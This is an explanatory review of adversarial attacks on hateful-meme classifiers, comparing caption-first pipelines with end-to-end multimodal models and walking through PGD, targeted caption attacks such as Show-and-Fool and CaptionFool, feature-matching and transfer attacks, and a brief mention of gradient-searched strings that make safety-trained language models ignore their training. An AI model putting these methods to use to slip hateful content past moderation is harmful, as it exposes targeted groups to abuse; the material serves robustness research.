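# Adversarial robustness of caption-first image-text classifiers compared with end-to-end multimodal models

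## What are caption-first and end-to-end classifiers, and what counts as an attack?

An image-text classifier assigns a label to a picture and its accompanying text. Moderators use such classifiers to find hateful memes, and similar ones can sort social media posts or product listings. The two main designs are caption-first and end-to-end. A caption-first pipeline turns the picture into a written description and then picks the label based on text. An end-to-end model takes in pixels and words together and returns the label without first writing a description. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input to make the classifier fail.

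Adding a caption step could make a classifier more robust or less. A ten-word caption omits nearly everything in an image, and may well omit a faint disturbance of the pixels. But the captioner (the model that writes the caption) is itself a neural network working on pixels, and if it writes a wrong caption, a classifier that receives only text can't check it against the image. No published study appears to have tested both designs on the same classification task with matched attacks tailored to each system. The comparison therefore relies on related experiments, which are easy to misread without precise terms for the designs and the attacks.

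### One meme, four designs

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), which introduced Facebook's dataset of 10,000 memes, gives the example of "love the way you smell today" printed over a photograph of a skunk, which is an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment, and keeping the skunk but changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a harmless remark about animals. The paper calls such a minimal swap a benign confounder. The dataset includes many of them so that a system using only the words, or only the picture, would do badly.

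In a caption-only pipeline, a captioner g turns the image x into a caption c = g(x), and a text classifier h predicts the label y = h(c, t) from the caption and the accompanying text t. For the skunk meme, g might return "a skunk standing in the grass", which would give h all the information it needs. If g returned "a small animal in a field", the caption would omit the detail that makes the meme insulting. Because h receives only c and t, a change to the pixels cannot change the label unless it changes the wording of the caption.

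A caption-augmented model receives the caption as well as the image, so its label is y = f(x, t, c), again with c = g(x). If the caption wrongly mentions roses while the visual features still indicate a skunk, the label depends on how much weight the model learned to give each.

Self-captioning uses a single multimodal model M for both captioning and classification. The model first writes a caption c = M(x, t) and then chooses a label y = M(x, t, c), with the image still available. For example, the prompt in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) instructs the model to describe the picture, state the literal meaning of the text, explain how the two interact, give a confidence score, and finish with a verdict of hateful or not hateful. The description and the verdict both rely on the same vision encoder (the network that turns pixels into numerical features), so disturbing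 that encoder can affect the label both directly and through the description.

An end-to-end model is y = f(x, t). In the systems that *Beyond Hate* (2026) evaluates, such as LLaVA-1.6, the encoder converts the image into visual tokens, and a language model processes these alongside the text tokens and outputs "Hateful" or "Neutral". This output is the label itself, not a description for a later stage to use.

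| Design | Caption | Label | What the final stage receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-only | c = g(x) | h(c, t) | text alone |
| Caption-augmented | c = g(x) | f(x, t, c) | image, text and another model's caption |
| Self-captioning | c = M(x, t) | M(x, t, c) | image, text and the model's own caption |
| End-to-end | none | f(x, t) | image and text |

Caption-first and end-to-end describe how models are connected, and one project can use both. *Labels or Input?* (Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee, 2025) classifies memes with a multimodal model applied to image and text. But to find out whether the hate is in the picture or the words, it uses a text-only model that reads a generated description of the picture.

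In a meme, the text t is part of the image and has to be extracted. Caption-only systems usually run character-recognition software, paint over the lettering, and then caption what remains. An attacker who alters pixels may therefore change t as well as the caption c. To compare systems fairly, researchers have to specify whether the text is supplied separately or extracted from the same pixels.

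### Why anyone adds a caption

Researchers studying hateful memes took up caption-first classification because the multimodal models of the time performed poorly on the task and language models contained more knowledge about the world. It was not originally intended as a defence.

In *Caption Enriched Samples for Improving Hateful Memes Detection*, Blaier, Malkiel and Wolf (2021) wanted the classifier to detect the contrast between a meme's image and the text over it. They ran an off-the-shelf captioner on the Facebook memes and gave the captions, each at most 15 words long, to four existing models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

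| Model | Input without captions | Test AUROC without captions | With captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 65.08 | 70.70 |
| RoBERTa | text | 65.77 | 72.37 |
| VisualBERT | image and text | 71.41 | 72.93 |
| ViLBERT | image and text | 70.03 | 72.59 |

The text-only models gained most, as one would expect, since the caption was their only information about the picture. Extra training on the meme text without captions barely improved their results on the validation set, so the captions do seem responsible. The same paper also gives examples of captioning errors. In one, the captioner described a shoe coming out of the ocean as a dog with a frisbee, and VisualBERT, which had correctly flagged the meme without a caption, now classified it as harmless. In another, the captioner mistook a pig for a cow, but the final label was still correct.

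In *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) present PromptHate, which converts the whole meme to text before classifying it. They argue that understanding a meme often takes background knowledge, such as the fact that Muslims do not eat pork, which a language model has absorbed from its training text but a few thousand labelled memes cannot supply. The system extracts the meme's text, erases it from the image, and captions the cleaned image with ClipCap. It then gives RoBERTa the meme text, the caption and the unfinished sentence "It was ...", along with one harmless and one hateful example. If "bad" is a more likely ending than "good", the system labels the meme hateful.

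The accuracy of a caption-first classifier depends a good deal on which model writes the captions. With a ClipCap trained on COCO, a collection of plainly described photographs, PromptHate reached 70.20% accuracy on 500 Facebook memes. With a ClipCap trained on Conceptual Captions, which comes from web pages, it reached 72.98%. The gap was wider on a second dataset, of memes about COVID-19, with 78.38% for the COCO captioner and 84.47% for the Conceptual Captions one. Everything after the captioner was the same, so changing the captioner moved accuracy by about three to six points without any attack.

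Besides captions, PromptHate used tags naming recognised entities in the image and the apparent demographics of any people shown. *Pro-Cap* (Cao, Hee and colleagues, 2023) reports that its accuracy was 67.82% without these tags. *Pro-Cap* replaced ClipCap with BLIP-2, a stronger model that can answer questions about an image, and asked it about race, gender, religion, nationality, disability and animals. Accuracy without tags rose to 72.28%. A general description from BLIP-2 alone gave 70.08%, so about half the gain came from the better captioner and half from the questions.

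Studies disagree about whether captions help models that already have the image. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) tested hate classifiers on kinds of memes absent from their training data. Captions helped the text-only classifiers slightly, with BERT's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rising from 0.51 to 0.52. But when they trained a multimodal classifier with captions, its F1 fell by 0.02 on average, and on the Facebook memes it fell from 0.62 to 0.48 with captions in both training and testing. That seems to contradict Blaier and colleagues, who saw multimodal models improve on the same dataset, but the two studies used different captioners and different kinds of model. VisualBERT and ViLBERT have layers that relate words to regions of the image, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues tried captions on only one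 multimodal model, which processes image and text separately and joins the results at the end. Their experiment is therefore not enough to show that captions hurt multimodal models in general.

Aggarwal and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to the decision by hiding words and image patches and observing how the output changed. The text accounted for 83% of the decision on average when the classifier was trained without captions and 52% when it was trained with them, so adding captions made the classifier rely more on the image. If this holds generally, an attacker who controls the pixels might have more influence over a caption-augmented model than over the plain model, but a measurement on unaltered memes can't show whether that is true.

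These systems are old for the field, and their language models are far smaller than current ones, but recent work still uses the caption-only approach with larger models. *Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system called U-CoT+. A multimodal model with 7 billion parameters first answers a series of simple questions about a meme, and a text-only language model merges the answers into one description. The text-only model then uses written guidelines to reason its way to a verdict. The system separates recognising what a picture contains from judging whether it is harmful because these are different skills, and small multimodal models do poorly when they must do both at once. The split also lets moderators read the reasoning behind a verdict and change the policy by editing the guidelines.

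On the Facebook memes, U-CoT+ reached 72.9%, against 60.4% and 64.2% for two 7-billion-parameter multimodal models that judged the memes directly. Much of that gap comes from the guidelines and the larger text-only judge, which had 12 billion parameters in the best run, rather than from the caption. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and no guidelines, U-CoT+ scored 66.7%, only 2.5 points above the better of the two direct models, and on the COVID-19 memes this version did worse than both. A multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the task scored 82.1%. For accuracy, captioning is therefore now mostly attractive to people who cannot or will not train a large model.

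The main weakness of caption-first classifiers is still that captions can omit details the classifier needs. Pan and colleagues ask about race, gender and disability separately because safety-trained multimodal models tend to write "a person" and leave such details out. *SAFE-MEME* (Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 described a scene of slaves at work in a field as people engaged in agricultural activities by a river. The description contains nothing false, but no text classifier could recover the meme's meaning from it.

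Other work uses the image as an input all the way to the final classification. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) uses a multimodal model's internal features instead of its decoded text. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) trains a model first on background knowledge and then on the verdict, with the best results so far on three benchmarks. *What Do You See?* (Abdelhamed, Afifi and Go, 2024) applies the caption-augmented design to ordinary photographs. It has Google's Gemini describe the image and guess its class, converts both answers into feature vectors, and averages these with the features of the image itself. Accuracy over ten datasets was on average 6.2 points higher than with earlier methods. An attacker would have to shift the average of three vectors, but all three are derived from the same pixels.

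### What counts as an attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. For images the usual form is x′ = x + δ, where δ is a pattern of small changes called the perturbation. The size of δ has to be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a skunk with one of roses, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. It counts as an attack when the classifier treats the picture as roses although any person would still see a skunk.

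The standard limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Budgets of this size are still in use. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests attacks on captions at up to 8/255.

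Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are not bound by this rule. Somebody posting a hateful meme can crop it, add stickers or rewrite the text. They defend the budget on the grounds that it makes results comparable, and that a system which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones. However, a system that withstands tiny changes may still fail under less restricted ones.

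An attack also needs a goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a specific output that the attacker chose beforehand. With only two labels these goals are equivalent, but the direction of the change still matters. The skunk meme's creator needs "harmful" to become "harmless", while somebody trying to get a rival's post removed needs the reverse. For a captioner the two goals are very different, because a caption can be wrong in many ways and only a few of them would change the label. Counting damaged captions therefore measures something different from counting flipped labels, and the dog with the frisbee and the pig that became a cow show that the two counts can differ.

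Vassilev, who works on attack terminology at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacker knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, which is quite realistic for caption-first pipelines, since a company may combine a public captioner with a private text classifier. Attackers without access to the target can still attempt a transfer attack, in which they compute a perturbation on their own model and hope it also works on the target.

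A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. A report that one design is more robust than another therefore means little if the attacker knew less about that design.

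Carlini and colleagues also require the attack to be adaptive, meaning that its designer knows how the system and its defences work and seriously tries to defeat them. Running a stock attack at its default settings shows very little, because its designers tuned it against other systems.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 memes correctly and an attack flips 35 of those. Robust accuracy is then 35%. The attack success rate is 50% if we count only the memes the classifier originally got right, and 35% if we also count those it already got wrong, which an attacker has no need to change. The choice matters for memes because clean accuracy is still far from perfect. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several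 large general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 354 harmful and harmless memes without task-specific training, and they did not fully solve the task.

### Projected gradient descent

Most image attacks in this field are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack.

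The method needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If an end-to-end model gives the skunk meme a 90% probability of being harmful, the loss is about 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 20%, where the model would call the meme harmless, it is 1.61. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the image to raise it.

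For this the attacker computes the gradient, which tells for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it. One step of the attack is

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ, t), y)) ]

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, regardless of how strongly it affects the loss. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to that range. For this kind of budget, that means clipping each pixel value separately (*Finite Gaussian Neurons*, 2023).

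If a single value in the skunk's fur starts at 120 and the budget is 8 levels, it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 125, and moves in steps of 2. The gradient there is positive, so the value goes up to 127. The gradient is positive again, which would bring the value to 129, but clipping returns it to 128. By the third step the other pixels have changed and the gradient for this value has turned negative, so it drops to 126. PGD updates all the other values in the same way at the same time, usually for some tens of steps. A targeted attack instead uses the loss for the desired output and steps downhill. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full budget, from 120 to 128, without recomputing the gradient along the way.

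PGD may miss the worst case, because it climbs to a local peak of the loss and a higher one may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were small image classifiers, so applying the conjecture to a large multimodal model is an extrapolation, and accuracy under PGD is best read as an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

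PGD needs a gradient from the label back to the pixels, but in a caption-only pipeline, h(g(x), t), the path breaks at the caption. The captioner picks whole words, so a tiny change in one pixel either leaves a word as it was or replaces it, and the gradient of the label loss is zero or undefined. A tester who ran PGD on the label would see it fail and might report a robust classifier. Carlini and colleagues warn against this inference because disrupted gradients can stop an attack that depends on them without removing any adversarial examples. An adaptive attacker would aim PGD at the captioner, using a loss that rewards the words of a chosen caption. If the attack makes g write "a bunch of roses" for the skunk image, h receives the text of the benign confounder, for which "harmless" is the correct label.

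## What do adversarial examples in other tasks lead us to expect?

Researchers attacked classifiers for years before anyone tried to control a caption. They started with systems that return a single label, then attacked systems that return transcripts, answers to questions or boxes around objects. Most of these experiments tested neither a caption-first pipeline nor an end-to-end image-text classifier. But both designs contain networks similar to those tested, so the results give some idea of how each might fail.

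### The first attacks on classifiers

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score and got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time with only 5 to 10 added keywords. It did nearly as well when the attacker could not see the detector's parameters and instead trained a copy on 100 files labeled by the detector.

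Neural networks that detect malicious files at first seemed much harder to evade. Their score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the attack succeeded clearly more often. A caption-only pipeline could look robust for a similar reason, because the gradient can't pass through the caption.

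Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label of their choice. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that were typically 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise about sixteen times as large left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

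Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this difference with simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the score the same way, and the total is

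ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Take a picture with 150,528 values, a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01. The score then shifts by about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift it by about 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small input changes to add up to a large change in output. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack introduced in the same paper. A network that normally made few errors on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, but people can still read such digits easily.

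This reasoning should apply to a captioner as much as to an end-to-end model, since both take in thousands of pixel values. It's harder to apply to a text classifier that reads a ten-word caption, because an attacker can make changes in only ten places, and every change has to be a whole word.

### Objects and speech

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, and a segmentation network assigns a label to every pixel. An attacker has to cause many errors at once to defeat either one. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) gave each box or pixel a random wrong label as its target, added up the losses and followed the gradient of the sum. Once the network mislabeled a box or pixel, they dropped its loss from the sum.

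Detectors were harder to attack because they first propose regions and then classify them. A perturbation that spoils the original regions may lead the detector to propose new ones and classify those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of the usual 300, so that any new region would be close to one already under attack. Changes that people could not see then lowered one detector's accuracy score from 69.14 to 5.92 out of 100, and a segmentation network's from 65.49 to 4.09. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the scores were 68.68 and 65.47, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes rather than their size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes such attacks as well established for detection, segmentation and object tracking.

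Speech recognition is closer to captioning, because the output is a sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. In every case, they were able to alter the sound so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, returned exactly the chosen words. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it. With somewhat louder distortion, they could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence.

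DeepSpeech computes a probability for each possible letter 50 times per second before it chooses the letters of a transcript. The probability of a whole phrase varies smoothly with the sound, so the attack could use gradients to raise the probability of its target phrase without having to differentiate through the final choice of letters. Captioners also compute probabilities before they choose words, so producing discrete words shouldn't protect the captioner itself.

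The way the recogniser chose its final letters still affected the attack. A refined version needed less distortion, but it was guaranteed to work only if the recogniser chose the most likely letter at each step. Against a beam search, which compares many candidate phrases, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it. A near match counts as a failure for a speech attack, but a caption close to its target may still be wrong enough to change the label.

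Carlini and Wagner fed the altered files directly to the recogniser rather than playing them through a loudspeaker. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily hear the perturbations of that period. Qin and colleagues hid theirs beneath louder parts of the recording, confirmed with human listeners that the changes were effectively inaudible, and still had a 100% success rate on full sentences. Their perturbations also survived simulated room acoustics, but this doesn't show that they would work in a real room.

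### Why text is different

An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount because words are discrete. Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. However, a small step along that gradient usually produces numbers that don't match any word, so the attacker has to search through possible substitutions.

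The gradient can still guide this search. If e(w) is the list of numbers for the current word and e(w′) the list for a possible replacement, then

(e(w′) − e(w)) · ∇L

estimates how much the replacement would raise the loss L. The attacker tries the highest-scoring replacements and keeps those that work. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested this approach for discrete inputs in general. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, describe later versions, from HotFlip, which changes individual characters, to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which finds strings of text that make safety-trained language models ignore their training.

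Other attacks need no gradient. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction changes, then replaces the most influential words with similar ones until the label flips. If a ten-word sentence has 20 possible substitutes for each word, there are more than 16 trillion possible sentences, but one pass of this method needs at most 210 queries. It may miss a combination of words that would have worked, just as PGD may miss the worst perturbation. TextFooler nevertheless fooled BERT and two older kinds of network, both at classifying texts and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

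The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change. Readers will notice any new word, so researchers usually require the altered text to keep its meaning. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler's changes preserved meaning and that people still assigned the original labels. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) disagreed about attacks of this type in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual substitutions from four attacks and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Training on similar altered texts and adding a processing step afterwards reduced the success rates of the best attacks to below 5%. A high success rate against a text classifier can therefore come from a loose definition of "same meaning", a problem that hardly arises with an 8/255 pixel budget.

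Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept each paragraph's original wording and added one sentence that resembled the question without answering it. In one example, a model was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gave the answer, John Elway, but the model answered "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across 16 models, the average F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When they added ten words of optimised gibberish instead of a sentence, the average for four models was 7%.

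People were much less affected. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was picked at random, and to 79.5 when it was whichever sentence hurt the model most, though Jia and Liang attributed much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes. They concluded that the models had the opposite weakness from image classifiers, which react to changes that don't matter. The models failed to react to a change of name and number that made the added sentence irrelevant.

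In a caption-only pipeline, an attacker who edits the post's text must preserve its meaning, but one who alters the pixels can change the caption's meaning because users never read the caption. A text classifier that handles synonyms perfectly would not protect against this second attack. The attacker is limited only by which captions a small change to the pixels can produce.

### An early test on vision-language models

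Models that combine images and language often use attention, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others, or localisation, which finds a region before the model describes it. We might expect both to make a model more robust. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they protect a model from an attacker with white-box access.

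The first attack targeted DenseCap, which finds regions in an image and writes a caption for each. The goal was to leave the regions in place but give them all the same irrelevant caption. Across 1,000 images and five target captions, the attack failed in only 17 of 5,000 cases. This used a generous definition of success, which required only one of the model's five most confident captions to resemble the target. When the top caption had to match the target exactly, the attack still worked on more than half of the images for three of the five targets. In one case, DenseCap correctly located some plates but captioned them "a window on a building".

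The other targets were two visual question answering models, which receive an image and a question. Such models usually choose from about 3,000 common answers, so they are in effect end-to-end image-text classifiers with unusually many labels. MCB uses the same network for every question, while N2NMN assembles a different one for each. Both models gave the attacker's answer on all 100 hand-picked examples and on about 94% to 96% of 30,000 combinations of images, questions and target answers. Attention did not protect the models, because the perturbation redirected it. In a picture with a stop sign, both models focused on a nearby street sign instead and gave the wrong answer.

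Xu and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 20 brightness levels, and most of their perturbations were around 10 or less. Under the 8/255 limit that is common today, this measure cannot exceed 8, so their success rates might have been lower.

### Do these patterns hold for current models?

None of these more complex outputs prevented attacks, and output complexity still does not seem to prevent them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) analysed 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, 58 of which involved images or video. It found that the known weaknesses of vision encoders persist in multimodal models, where the errors pass into the generated text. Kapoor and colleagues likewise conclude that a multimodal model inherits the vulnerabilities of every type of input it accepts. Surveys are good evidence that complexity is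 not a defence, but they mostly cover attacks that worked well enough to publish, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks fail.

Perturbations also transfer between models, though how well depends on what the models have in common. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered to fool one model on other models, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, and the highest were between linear classifiers that differed in a single training setting. Xie and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one detector cut the score of a detector with the same architecture but more training data from 61.07 to 22.15. The same perturbation lowered the score of a detector with a different architecture, VGG, only from 69.14 to 66.01. A perturbation made for a VGG segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's score more, from 68.88 to 56.33, even though segmentation and detection are different tasks.

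Adversarial images also transferred between the two question answering models. Of 100 images that fooled MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and of 100 that fooled N2NMN, 60 also fooled MCB. Xu and colleagues attributed this to both models using image features from the same pretrained network, ResNet-152. In one recent attack that Jain and colleagues cover, perturbations computed on vision encoders that the attackers could fully inspect made Google's Bard chatbot describe images incorrectly. If a captioner and an end-to-end model share a vision encoder, one perturbation may well disrupt both. A company that builds a caption-only pipeline around a public captioner may also gain little protection from keeping its text classifier secret.

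The evidence that context limits the damage is weaker. When Xu and colleagues chose target answers that made no sense for the question, such as "partly" for "What animal is next to the man?", their attack's success rate dropped to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and changing the image could rarely override that. This would do little to protect a meme classifier's label, because "harmful" and "harmless" are both sensible answers to every input. It might stop a captioner from writing nonsense, but not from writing a plausible wrong caption such as "a bunch of roses".

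Accompanying text could still help by outweighing a misleading image. Jain and colleagues report that several current vision-language models rely much more on text than on images. They treat this as a weakness because such a model may fail to check misleading text against the picture. Relying on text might make a model harder to fool through pixels alone, but it would also make the model worse at memes like the skunk one, where the words are harmless without the picture.

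## How can a small change to an image control its caption?

An attacker can alter the pixels of a skunk photograph so that a model captions it as roses. Researchers have published three ways of doing this, which differ mainly in how much the attacker needs to know about the model. An attacker who can inspect the whole captioner can directly raise the probability of a chosen sentence. An attacker who knows only the vision encoder can make the picture's features resemble those of another picture. Against a closed model, the attacker computes the change on other encoders and hopes that it transfers.

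### Raising the probability of a chosen sentence

A captioner writes one word at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every word it knows, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption S₁, …, S_N is the product of these numbers, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

L(x + δ) = −Σₜ log P(Sₜ | x + δ, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The attacker chooses a target caption and adjusts δ to reduce L. During the attack, the captioner receives the earlier words of the target caption instead of the words it generates. The gradient therefore does not have to pass through the selection of a word, the step at which an attack on the final label of a caption-only pipeline fails.

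Suppose that, for the skunk picture, a captioner gives the words of "a bunch of roses" probabilities of 0.6, 0.001, 0.99 and 0.01, each given the words before it. The loss is about 12, and nearly all of it comes from "bunch" and "roses", so the gradient comes mostly from those two words. If the attack changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8, 0.99 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.7. Each target word is now the most likely at its position, so a captioner that always picks the most likely word will write "a bunch of roses".

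Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, used this idea in an early attack called Show-and-Fool. They minimised the caption loss and the size of the perturbation together, with no fixed limit on that size. They also tried a second loss, which stops counting a target word once its score exceeds every other word's by a set margin, so that the attack can concentrate on target words that haven't reached the margin. They attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioner that was already somewhat dated but had the standard design of the time.

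The attack was tested on 1,000 photographs. The target for each was a caption that Show-and-Tell had written for a different photograph. The attack made Show-and-Tell produce the exact target caption for 95.8% of the photographs. It captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". Most of the failed attempts still produced captions close to the target. The changes to the images were tiny. If the images were 299 pixels square, the usual size for this captioner's encoder, the average distortion corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about half a brightness level.

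The target captions were taken from other pictures, which ensured that the captioner was able to write them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can make the captioner write a sentence unlike anything in its training data. This hardly limits an attacker who wants a hateful meme to pass as harmless, because an ordinary caption of a harmless picture is enough.

An attacker may not need to specify a whole caption. In a second version of the attack, Chen and colleagues specified one to three keywords and left the captioner to generate the rest of the sentence. This version succeeded on 96% to 97.5% of images. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the captioner described a picture of a cake as "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

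They also tested whether images altered to fool one captioner worked on a second, Show-Attend-and-Tell, which uses the same type of encoder with different parameters. They compared captions with BLEU-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. After the strongest attack, the second captioner's captions scored 0.53 against the target captions and 0.34 against its own original captions. The two captioners scored 0.65 against each other on unaltered images, so 0.53 is fairly close to the most one could expect. But this attack needed about ten times as much distortion as the attack on the first captioner.

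A recent attack uses the same kind of loss on a more modern captioner. In *CaptionFool* (2026), Parekh attacks BLIP, which splits an image into small squares, or patches, and relates them to one another through attention. The attack finds a single pattern that works on any image, by minimising

Σₓ L(x + δ ⊙ M)

over a small set of sample images. The mask M is 1 for a few patches and 0 everywhere else, so δ changes only those patches. Parekh places them where BLIP's attention is usually strongest, computes the pattern on 20 photographs, and tests it on 50 others from a different collection.

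| Type of target word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Offensive | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Offensive slang | 46% | 78% | 95% |

*Average share of test images on which the attack succeeded*

BLIP divides its input into 577 patches by Parekh's count, so seven patches cover about 1.2% of the image. The harmless words included "balloon" and "eschew", which do not occur in the COCO captions used to train BLIP for captioning. That partly answers the question Show-and-Fool left open, although these words may have appeared in the web data used for BLIP's earlier training.

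Parekh argues that slang in a generated caption could get past moderation filters that look for listed words, but the paper reports no test on an actual filter. In a caption-only classifier, an offensive word in the caption would more likely cause an innocent picture to be removed. The harmless words, such as "balloon", are better evidence that a hateful picture could get past the classifier, though adding one to a caption does not necessarily remove what made the caption hateful.

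CaptionFool limits how many patches change rather than how much each pixel changes, so the altered patches may well be visible. A version that spread the changes over the image had to alter 20% to 35% of the pixels. The attack also needs white-box access, and Parekh tested only one captioner, BLIP. The attack is worrying because someone who has computed the pattern once can paste it onto any number of posts.

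### Copying the features of another picture

An attack designed using only the vision encoder may not control the caption, even though the captioner gets all its information about the image from that encoder. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2017 on Show-and-Tell, whose encoder was originally an image classifier. They used two standard attacks to make that classifier return a chosen wrong label, such as "broccoli". Both worked on every image. But when they gave the same images to the captioner, the caption reflected the new label only 22% of the time with one attack and 35% with the other, even though they counted "vegetable" or "food" as a match for "broccoli".

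The reason is that the captioner does not use the classifier's label. It reads the features from a hidden layer just before it, and an attack can change the label while leaving much of those features as they were. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aimed at the hidden layer. They chose a second picture as the target and minimised

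‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_target)‖²

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the hidden layer computes for image x. If the two lists become nearly equal, the language part of the captioner has almost the same input as it would for the target picture, and should write almost the same caption. The attacker doesn't need to know how that part works. The attacker doesn't even choose a sentence, only a picture that would produce a suitable one.

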